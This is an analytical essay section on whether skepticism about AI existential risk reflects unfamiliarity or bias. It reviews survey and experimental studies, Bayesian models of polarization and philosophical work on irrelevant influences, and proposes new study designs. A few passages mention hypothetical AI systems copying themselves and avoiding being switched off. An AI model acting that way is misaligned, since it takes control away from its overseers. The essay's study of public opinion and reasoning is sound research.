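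Respondents may not all have meant the same thing by their numbers. In a comment on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a reader on the forum LessWrong said the question would be hard to answer because "substantially disempowered" could mean almost anything. Someone who took it to mean that people would depend on machines for most decisions could reasonably answer 50% without expecting a disaster.

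### The Harvard talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

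For the main question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

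The results varied with how much people said they had heard about the subject before:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

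If unfamiliarity explains skepticism, concern should rise most among the people who knew least, as it did here. Those people should also have been the least worried before the talk, but they weren't. After the talk, prior exposure and people's estimates had a correlation of −0.25, because newcomers now gave higher estimates than people who already knew the subject. Someone who surveyed this audience only after the talk might have concluded that ignorance makes people afraid of AI.

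### What 3,734 to 1 compares

Kestin and Soares report that their result favors a real upward shift by a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. The figure uses only the 35 people who changed their answers. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of any particular sequence of 29 rises and six falls would be 0.5 to the power of 35. The rival hypothesis is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, about 83%. The ratio is

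(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

Kestin and Soares chose 83% after seeing the data because it fits better than any other rate, so the comparison exaggerates the evidence. The same method would favor some rival hypothesis even if people had decided by tossing coins, unless the tosses split exactly evenly.

A fairer comparison gives equal weight to every possible rate, from nobody moving up to everybody moving up, and averages how well the rates predict the result. This gives about 590 to 1, which is still ample evidence that the audience moved upward. Dropout also does little to weaken the conclusion. Forty people answered only the first survey, and falls would have had to outnumber rises by 23 among them for the overall rises and falls to balance.

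The correction matters more for the small groups. For the 15 people with little prior exposure, Kestin and Soares give a ratio of 512 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that anyone who moves will certainly go up, compared with an even chance of going up or down. Spreading belief evenly over the possible chances of going up reduces the ratio to about 51 to 1. For the self-described experts, the published ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of a downward shift becomes 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections raised in the conversation, but they call the finding tentative. Only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to need an explanation.

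### What else could have moved the audience

A likelihood ratio of 590 to 1 against an even chance doesn't show why people changed their estimates. Either a sound argument or a charming speaker with a bad one would raise them. The survey had no control group, such as an audience that heard a different speaker argue that people will keep AI under control. If such an audience had lowered its estimates by as much, it would have been hard to attribute either change to the quality of the argument.

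Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to an hour-long warning may have felt pressure to report more worry. The polling was anonymous, which reduces that pressure, but people can want to agree with a speaker even when nobody is checking. Soares, a co-author of the study, had also just presented a book about the danger. An independent team would have had less stake in the result and might have described it more cautiously, though this is no reason to doubt the counts.

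The event was designed to be two-sided. Kestin collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety, and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But Soares was the only invited speaker, and his role was to answer the objections. In AI Impacts' polls, the counterarguments came last and most people who changed their answers lowered them. At Harvard, Soares, who was worried about AI, could reply to the objections, and most people raised their answers. Which side came last is a plausible reason for the opposite results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause.

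Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only in the second survey, after the talk, which weakens the comparison between newcomers and experts. People surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, while people whose minds it didn't change might have decided that they had already known it all. If enough people did this, those who said they had known little would appear easier to persuade even if prior knowledge made no difference.

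They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, and took this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. It probably means that many weren't answering at random. But it doesn't show that they weighed the evidence well, since hearing one side of a case at length can make people overconfident.

The audience probably included few skeptics, since 93% of the matched participants already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey would also have missed most changes among any skeptics who did attend, because its lowest range was "under 5%". Someone whose estimate rose thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, would have chosen the same range both times.

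### Randomized trials of warnings

A control group solves some of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar in each group.

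Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

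Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as critics such as Timnit Gebru have argued. They found no consistent sign that it does, and people remained more worried about present harms whichever headlines they read. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether skepticism comes from unfamiliarity than their size suggests. People can learn from a headline that scientists are worried without learning why, and those who become more worried may just trust newspapers. Hoes and Gilardi also realized after the first experiment that their question about capability might mix up how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be.

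Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller group more to read. They showed 100 people excerpts from three articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, and kept the 97 who passed a comprehension test. Their paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little or no immediate effect.

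These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the evidence with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that average over a range of possible effects instead of picking the best-fitting one afterward. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for faith in safety testing.

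The participants were randomly assigned to their reading, but these two figures don't use that assignment because they compare the same readers before and after. The questions about safety testing also changed, to avoid repetition, so people might have appeared less confident only because the second set was harder to agree with. Comparing these readers with those who got a neutral packet would help, and Hou and colleagues have published the data needed to do this. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more secure.

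The study included statements closer to the argument for catastrophe, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The evidence was too weak to show whether readers had changed their minds about these statements. An alarming article can therefore lower readers' opinion of AI without clearly convincing them of the step that would make it an existential threat. Researchers who measured only whether readers were more worried would count them as persuaded by the argument.

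Other experiments suggest that the way a warning is presented can affect how people respond. Tabi Ward led a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Participants read a story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons, that either focused on an individual victim or used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds of story raised concern, but those with a victim raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The extra concern can't be a response to stronger evidence, because one victim's story is weaker evidence of a problem's size than statistics are. In an Oxford master's project with 1,200 Americans, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fear and the credibility of the message were the main influences on how dangerous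 people thought AI was. Fear is harder to defend as a guide to probability than credibility, which people can reasonably take into account.

Campaigners also run tests, but to learn what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and data centers, and leaving future catastrophes for last. These results don't show that people reject the argument, because a person may believe that AI could destroy humanity and still be more likely to call a politician about their child's school.

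How long these effects last is uncertain. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes an earlier study of 500 people in which videos and articles raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise in AI Impacts' main round. The researchers didn't check whether the increase lasted, but they cited earlier work suggesting that about half of such effects do. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, and Hou and colleagues took both measurements in one session. Gates's interviews with AI researchers included a follow-up months later but had no control group.

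### Persuading newcomers and persuading skeptics

Arguments for false claims can also persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and neither was consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative than did people who heard the case against it.

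Truth did make some difference to how persuasive the chatbots were. Those that argued against conspiracy theories produced more very large changes in belief, and those that argued for them became much less persuasive when the researchers told them to make only accurate claims. A rise in concern after reading accurate material about AI is therefore better evidence for the argument than a rise after reading exaggerations. It is still modest evidence, because an accurate account can leave out the best objections.

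Newcomers' reactions may reveal even less about skeptics. Suppose 100 people have never heard the case for catastrophe and all put the risk below 1%. A good talk moves 60 of them above 1%. Over the next year all 100 read the best objections, and 40 of the 60 go back below 1%, which leaves 80 informed skeptics. A researcher who tested the talk on the original 100 would find that it persuades most people, while one who tested it on these 80 would find that it persuades almost nobody. Both would be right, but neither result would show whether the 80 skeptics or the other 20 had judged the objections correctly.

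The Harvard result would be unsurprising under either explanation of informed skepticism. Suppose newcomers' estimates had a 90% chance of rising if skeptics simply don't know the arguments, and an 80% chance if skeptics know them and reasonably find them weak. The second figure is high because an argument can sound good at first even to people who reject it after long study. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would then give unfamiliarity a probability of about 53%, even if they were certain that the newcomers' estimates had risen.

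The experts' unchanged views are just as ambiguous, because a person who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their mind on hearing it again, whether or not it originally convinced them. Field likewise found no clear effect when AI experts read short warnings.

These experiments are more relevant to skeptics who really are new to the subject. Some of them would probably become more worried if they heard the arguments, at least for a while, and unfamiliarity may explain their skepticism. But such people were not typical of the public even in 2024. The median respondent in AI Impacts' polls started out far more worried than the superforecasters. By September 2026, most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Researchers who want to study skeptics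 can no longer recruit ordinary members of the public and assume that they start out unconcerned.

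## What the studies have in common and whether any tests for bias

Critics say that skeptics of AI catastrophe don't know the arguments for it or don't judge them fairly. Researchers have tested the first claim several times but have hardly ever tested the second. The studies below all exposed people to the arguments in some way.

| Study | Who the skeptics were | Exposure | Measure of understanding | Measure of motive | Which way people moved |
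|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 tournament | Most of the superforecasters | Four months, shared with many other subjects | None | None | Superforecasters slightly down, experts down |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 collaboration | 11 people chosen for low forecasts | Eight weeks, median 80 hours | Summaries of the other side's case | None | Skeptics barely up, concerned down |
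| Gates, interviews | AI researchers who rejected an argument on hearing it | About an hour | Replies to each argument | Type of employer | Half reported a lasting effect, direction unknown |
| Good Judgment, reviews of Carlsmith's report | Most of 21 superforecasters | A long report, then months of debate | Written reviews | None | Up, from 0.3% to 1% |
| Field, survey | AI experts who thought the risks overstated | A passage of under five minutes | Self-rated vocabulary | Type of employer | No clear change |
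| AI Impacts, polls | Some members of the public | A few lines | None | None | Slightly up, but down with counterarguments |
| Kestin and Soares, Harvard talk | Very few of the audience | About an hour | Self-rated exposure | None | Up |
| Hoes and Gilardi, headlines | Some members of the public | Five headlines | None | None | Slightly up |

Five of the eight studies measure understanding at least roughly. None really measures motive, since whether someone works for a company or a university is weak evidence of what they would lose if AI slowed down. The tournament found signs of bias among strong AI-risk proponents, but the evidence was their poor predictions of other people's forecasts, not what they wanted to be true. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning and worldviews that are hard to put into words as possible reasons their participants converged so little, but they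 leave the question open.

Many of the skeptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. These remarks fit badly with critics' usual suggestion that skeptics give low numbers to avoid unwelcome conclusions about what governments should do. Skeptics who did that would be expected to resist the conclusions too. The remarks are weak evidence because they are easy to make, but no one has collected even this much evidence for the critics' suggestion.

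### Why failing to agree doesn't prove bias

The tournament's lasting disagreement could have arisen without bias, because two people can update correctly on the same argument and end up further apart. A longer example shows how much evidence they may need before they agree.

Two unbiased people could start with the same estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as the two sides of the 2023 collaboration, 0.1% and 25%, and agree about what every piece of evidence means. Each piece of evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't would multiply both people's odds by ten.

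| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

After two pieces of evidence, the two sides are more than three times as far apart as when they began, and an observer who stopped there might conclude that one side was being stubborn. Few arguments about the future would multiply anyone's odds by ten. Eight weeks of conversation probably provided much weaker evidence than that, so two unbiased groups could easily have finished about as far apart as these did.

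Bias could still have determined their initial estimates. The table doesn't explain why one person began at 0.1% and the other at 25%, and a study that begins after people have formed their views can't explain it either.

### How the same evidence can push people in opposite directions

The views of the two people in the table move in the same direction. People with opposing views can also move further apart, each becoming more confident after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that this can be rational, although psychologists have often treated it as a sure sign of irrationality.

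In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they disagree about which player is stronger.

A medical example shows that this can happen even when people agree about how strong the evidence is. A patient has one of four diseases, L1, L2, Y1 or Y2, and the treatment depends only on whether it is an L or a Y. The test result is the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10%. One test comes back L1 and another Y1.

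Dr. A started out thinking that Y1 was 40% likely and L1 only 5%. The tests can't both be right, so Dr. A decides that the L1 result is probably the wrong one, and goes from 65% to 82% confident that the disease is a Y. Dr. B started with the opposite figures and goes from 65% to 82% confident that it is an L. Both have followed the rules of probability exactly, and the gap between their estimates has grown from 30 points to 65.

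People can rationally update in opposite directions on the same evidence only if some further belief affects what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues prove that if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis in dispute, and people agree about how, their beliefs must move in the same direction.

In disputes about AI, people's further beliefs often affect how they interpret evidence. In the 2023 collaboration, Ume would have found it reassuring if testers caught an AI copying itself and avoiding being switched off, while most of the concerned side would have found it alarming, because they disagreed about what kind of system would let its testers see this. Beliefs about who does the research can have the same effect. A skeptic who thinks that mostly worried people study AI risk will discount an alarming result and take a reassuring one seriously, while someone who thinks that AI companies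 control the research will do the opposite. Jern and colleagues use a similar assumption to explain a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became surer of their views.

A model like this shows only that people could have had good reasons for moving apart. Jern and colleagues tested 417 people on a version of the medical problem. Among participants whose information made it correct to become more certain, 43% did so when asked which test was more likely to be right, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong. The researchers call their results "qualified support" for their account.

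### Dorst's objection and his own model

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks these models leave out the important fact that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. A student choosing between a job at an AI safety group and one at an AI company can guess which would leave her more worried about AI in five years. Dr. A, by contrast, could not have guessed which way the tests would point. As with the cruxes, under standard probability theory a rational person can't expect her opinion to move in a particular direction. Dorst argues informally in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often change in ways that break this rule.

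Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that breaking this rule can be rational when evidence is ambiguous. In his example, you see some letters with gaps between them and have to say whether any real word fits. If you find one, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so he thinks you should stay near 50% confident that one exists.

Suppose you would find the word half the time if there was one. You then have a 25% chance of finding it and becoming certain. If you otherwise drop only to 45%, your average confidence after looking is

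0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45% ≈ 59%.

You could have predicted this rise before you started. At the beginning, you would have been roughly 50% sure that more than half of 100 such puzzles had solutions, and after all 100 you would be about 97% sure.

An orthodox Bayesian will object that you should have dropped to 33%, which would have kept the average at 50%. In this view, doubt about how well you searched is just another uncertainty to include in the calculation. Dorst rejects the assumption behind this objection because it implies that rational people can never be unsure whether they have been rational. He also points out that you can expect an update like this to make you more accurate. In this example, looking for the word cuts your expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.18, though dropping to 33% would cut it slightly further, to 0.17.

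Whoever is right about rationality, the example describes a plausible way for careful people to drift apart. A skeptic who looks for flaws in the case for catastrophe will be sure of each one he finds, but when he finds none, he may suspect that he missed something. Someone concerned about AI who looks for flaws in reassuring arguments will drift in the other direction. This can happen even if neither wants a particular conclusion to be true. Both could correct for the drift by looking equally hard for flaws in both sets of arguments, and someone who knows about the problem but doesn't do this has less of an excuse.

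### How researchers tested for bias about climate change

People who worry about climate change have accused skeptics of ignorance too. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested that explanation against the idea that people fit their beliefs to those of their social group. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 math problems.

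People who did better on the science and math questions were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, respectively. If ignorance made people unconcerned, they should have been more worried.

Values mattered far more. People who favored social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values rated it at 7.4. The gap was widest among people with the highest combined scores for science and math, which had a correlation of −0.12 with concern in the hierarchical group and 0.08 in the egalitarian one. If the hierarchical group had simply lacked knowledge, its best-informed members should have been closest to the other side. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way.

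Kahan and colleagues suggest that sharing their group's beliefs serves people's interests. An oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, but neither one's opinion will affect the climate. People who reason better are also better at finding evidence for whatever their group believes.

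That last part goes beyond the data. Each correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern, and the researchers never measured whether anyone feared losing friends. They call their explanation provisional and ask for experiments to test it. The quiz also tested general science, not climate science, so someone could get every answer right without knowing the case for concern.

Later work offers explanations that don't involve motive. *Rational Irrationality* models polarization over climate change with Bayesian networks, the method Jern and colleagues used, and treats it as a possible result of rational updating. If the two groups trust different scientists, for example, their well-informed members may have moved further apart because they learned more from the sources they trust. Dorst, who cites Kahan's work as part of the usual case that polarization is irrational, accepts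 most of the psychology but denies that it shows people are irrational.

The study is therefore better evidence against ignorance as an explanation than for bias. Its design would still be useful for AI, because Field's weak overall link between knowledge and concern could result from opposite links in different groups. If knowledge raised concern among people with friends in AI safety and lowered it equally among people with friends at AI companies, a survey with equal numbers of both might find no link. Checking this would take hundreds of respondents from each group and questions about whose good opinion they value.

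### Measuring what people have already heard

Any such study would also need a sound measure of what people knew beforehand. The Harvard survey lacked one because it asked about prior exposure only after the talk. A study of AI conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories used a better method.

In the second experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 903 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it. They then said how far they agreed with statements such as "I have heard many arguments against this belief before", whether they had discussed the theory with people who disagreed, and whether they had seriously considered that they might be wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the theory with an AI, read a single message about it, or talk to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and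 dogs.

The same questions about exposure would work for skeptics and for people worried about AI, but they would need to be paired with a knowledge test, because someone may have heard many arguments and remembered none, or heard the same bad one repeatedly. The two exposure questions also agreed only moderately with each other (reliability of 0.62, where 1 is perfect). That much measurement error would shrink a true correlation with belief change by about a fifth.

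### Four designs that would test the charge

One familiar way to test for bias is to give people the same study with different results and ask how good it is. If skeptics rate it lower when the result is alarming, that alone doesn't show bias, because a reasonable skeptic would do this too.

Imagine a skeptic who thinks there is a 5% chance that current AI systems resist being switched off. She expects 80% of studies that use a certain method to be sound. Sound studies get the right answer 95% of the time, and unsound ones are no better than a coin toss. A sound study then has only a 9.5% chance of reporting resistance, so if one does report it, the probability that it is sound falls to

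(0.80 × 0.095) / (0.80 × 0.095 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 43%.

If the same study reports no resistance, the probability rises to 88%. Her ratings differ by 45 points even though she has no motive. Jern and colleagues note that even the psychologists who ran the death-penalty experiment agreed that it can be reasonable to think less of a study because its result is surprising.

A better design would keep the evidence the same and vary whether the conclusion threatens the reader's interests. Researchers could show AI engineers an argument for stricter rules, telling a random half that the rules would cover their own kind of work and the other half that they would cover someone else's. For safety researchers, the conclusion could threaten either their own group's funding or another group's. The quality of the argument doesn't depend on whose interests it threatens, so a difference in ratings would be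 hard to explain without self-interest.

Paying people for accuracy is another way to separate what they believe from what they like to say. The 2022 tournament offered rewards to everyone, so it had no unpaid group for comparison. A new study could randomly offer half its participants a large bonus for predicting the results of completed but unpublished safety tests. If the two sides gave more similar answers when money was at stake, some of their usual disagreement probably doesn't reflect what they believe. This would work only for questions whose answers can be checked, and a bonus for predicting next month's test may not affect what anyone thinks about 2100. Researchers would also have to stop the paid group from doing more research than the unpaid group.

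Researchers could measure career interests by asking people what share of their wealth and expected income depends on AI. But people who think AI is safe are more willing to work for AI companies, so their opinions could explain their jobs. A better test would study people whose stake changed by luck. For example, a researcher could compare the views of applicants who barely won a place in a safety fellowship with those of applicants who barely missed one a year later, since the two groups should have started out much alike. However, fellowships also bring new friends and new information. A sudden change in the value of shares that employees already own would be a cleaner test, because it changes what they have to lose but tells them little about whether AI will stay under control.

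The last design would randomly assign about 120 skeptics to spend 80 hours studying either the case for catastrophe or another subject, with half in each group. If 30% of those who studied the case for catastrophe and 10% of the comparison group became substantially more worried, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2023 collaboration had 11 skeptics and no comparison group. The course should also focus on a few questions. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Peter McCluskey wished that participants had focused on questions such as when unaligned AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. An equal number of concerned people should spend 80 hours studying the best case for doubt.

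These are the results each explanation of skepticism predicts:

| Design | Unfamiliarity | Bias | Considered disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same argument, different cost to the reader | Same rating | Lower rating when the reader would pay | Same rating |
| Payment for accuracy | Gap stays, unless people do more research | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Stake in AI grows by luck | No change | Concern falls | No change |
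| 80 hours of study | Concern rises, most among those who knew least | Little change | Little change |

An experiment in which people study the arguments at length can't separate bias from considered disagreement. The other three experiments can, but they wouldn't show whether participants knew the arguments. Testing for both bias and unfamiliarity would therefore take at least two of these experiments, preferably on the same people.

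### From a biased cause to less weight

Even if one of these experiments found that money influences what AI engineers think about catastrophe, it would not show how much less their opinions should count. Philosophers call such factors irrelevant influences, meaning things that affect a belief without bearing on whether it is true. Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that practically every belief has some, so if they were all disqualifying, nobody would be entitled to believe much.

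Her main real-life example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students mostly rejected, although both groups knew the same arguments. He admitted that he probably believed in the distinction because he went to Oxford.

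Roger White, another philosopher, argues that Cohen should be bothered because equally capable people at Harvard think he is wrong, and that how he came to his view gives him no further reason for doubt. If White is right, talk of motives is mostly a distraction in the AI debate too, and what matters is whether informed and capable people disagree.

Vavova replies that a bad influence can be worrying even if everyone agrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. This seems right. If every AI researcher owned shares in AI companies, their agreement that AI was safe would not be very reassuring.

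Vavova's own answer is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. She illustrates this with an invented experiment. You read some data on pet therapy and conclude that it works. Then you learn that the researchers subliminally primed half of the participants to read the data that way, and they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that you weren't primed on the grounds that pet therapy does work.

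How far an expert's opinion should change your estimate depends on how the expert is influenced. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. An impartial expert would call AI safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 30% of the time if it was dangerous. An expert with a fortune in AI shares would call it safe 99% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it was dangerous. Your estimate should fall to about 8% if the impartial expert says AI is safe, but only to about 17% if the shareholder does.

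The shareholder's opinion that AI is safe still counts as some evidence, and a warning from the shareholder would count for much more. If the shareholder calls AI dangerous, your estimate should rise to 83%, compared with 64% if the impartial expert does. By the same reasoning, people whose jobs depend on AI being dangerous deserve less weight when they warn of danger and more when they say it has receded.

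All of this concerns how much to trust an opinion, and is not a reason for anyone to ignore an argument they can check themselves.

Vavova's principle is also meant for people examining their own beliefs, and it applies to concerned people as much as to skeptics. The student who took a job at an AI safety group, expecting it to make her more worried, is in much the same position as Cohen. She can't defend her choice of group by saying that it is right about the danger, because the group's influence is a reason to doubt that very belief. She could say that safety researchers have spent more time on the subject, and a friend at an AI company could say that engineers have more experience of how the systems behave. Both are independent reasons of a sort, and neither is obviously better. A record of accurate predictions would be better than either, but the Forecasting Research Institute found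 no link between short-run accuracy and views about existential risk. Unless she has some other reason to think her group is more reliable, she should be less sure of her opinion than the arguments for it make her feel, and so should her friend.

Some philosophers think two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they have different standards. One may put more trust in long theoretical arguments, for instance, as the concerned participants did in 2023. Vavova answers that an irrelevant influence can still lead you to break your own standards. This is a further reason to check, as David Mathers suggests, whether concerned people trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they can't defend their conclusion by appealing to different standards. A similar test for skeptics would be whether they accept long theoretical arguments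 with reassuring conclusions.

Evidence of bias will often be too vague to show how far anyone should change their view. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases, in which learning where a belief came from is a reason to worry about it but not to give it up. It is also a reason to check the belief. A skeptic could do the kind of reading and questioning that the 2023 collaboration provided, and a concerned person could spend three hours with the best-informed skeptics available and read material that skeptics had chosen.
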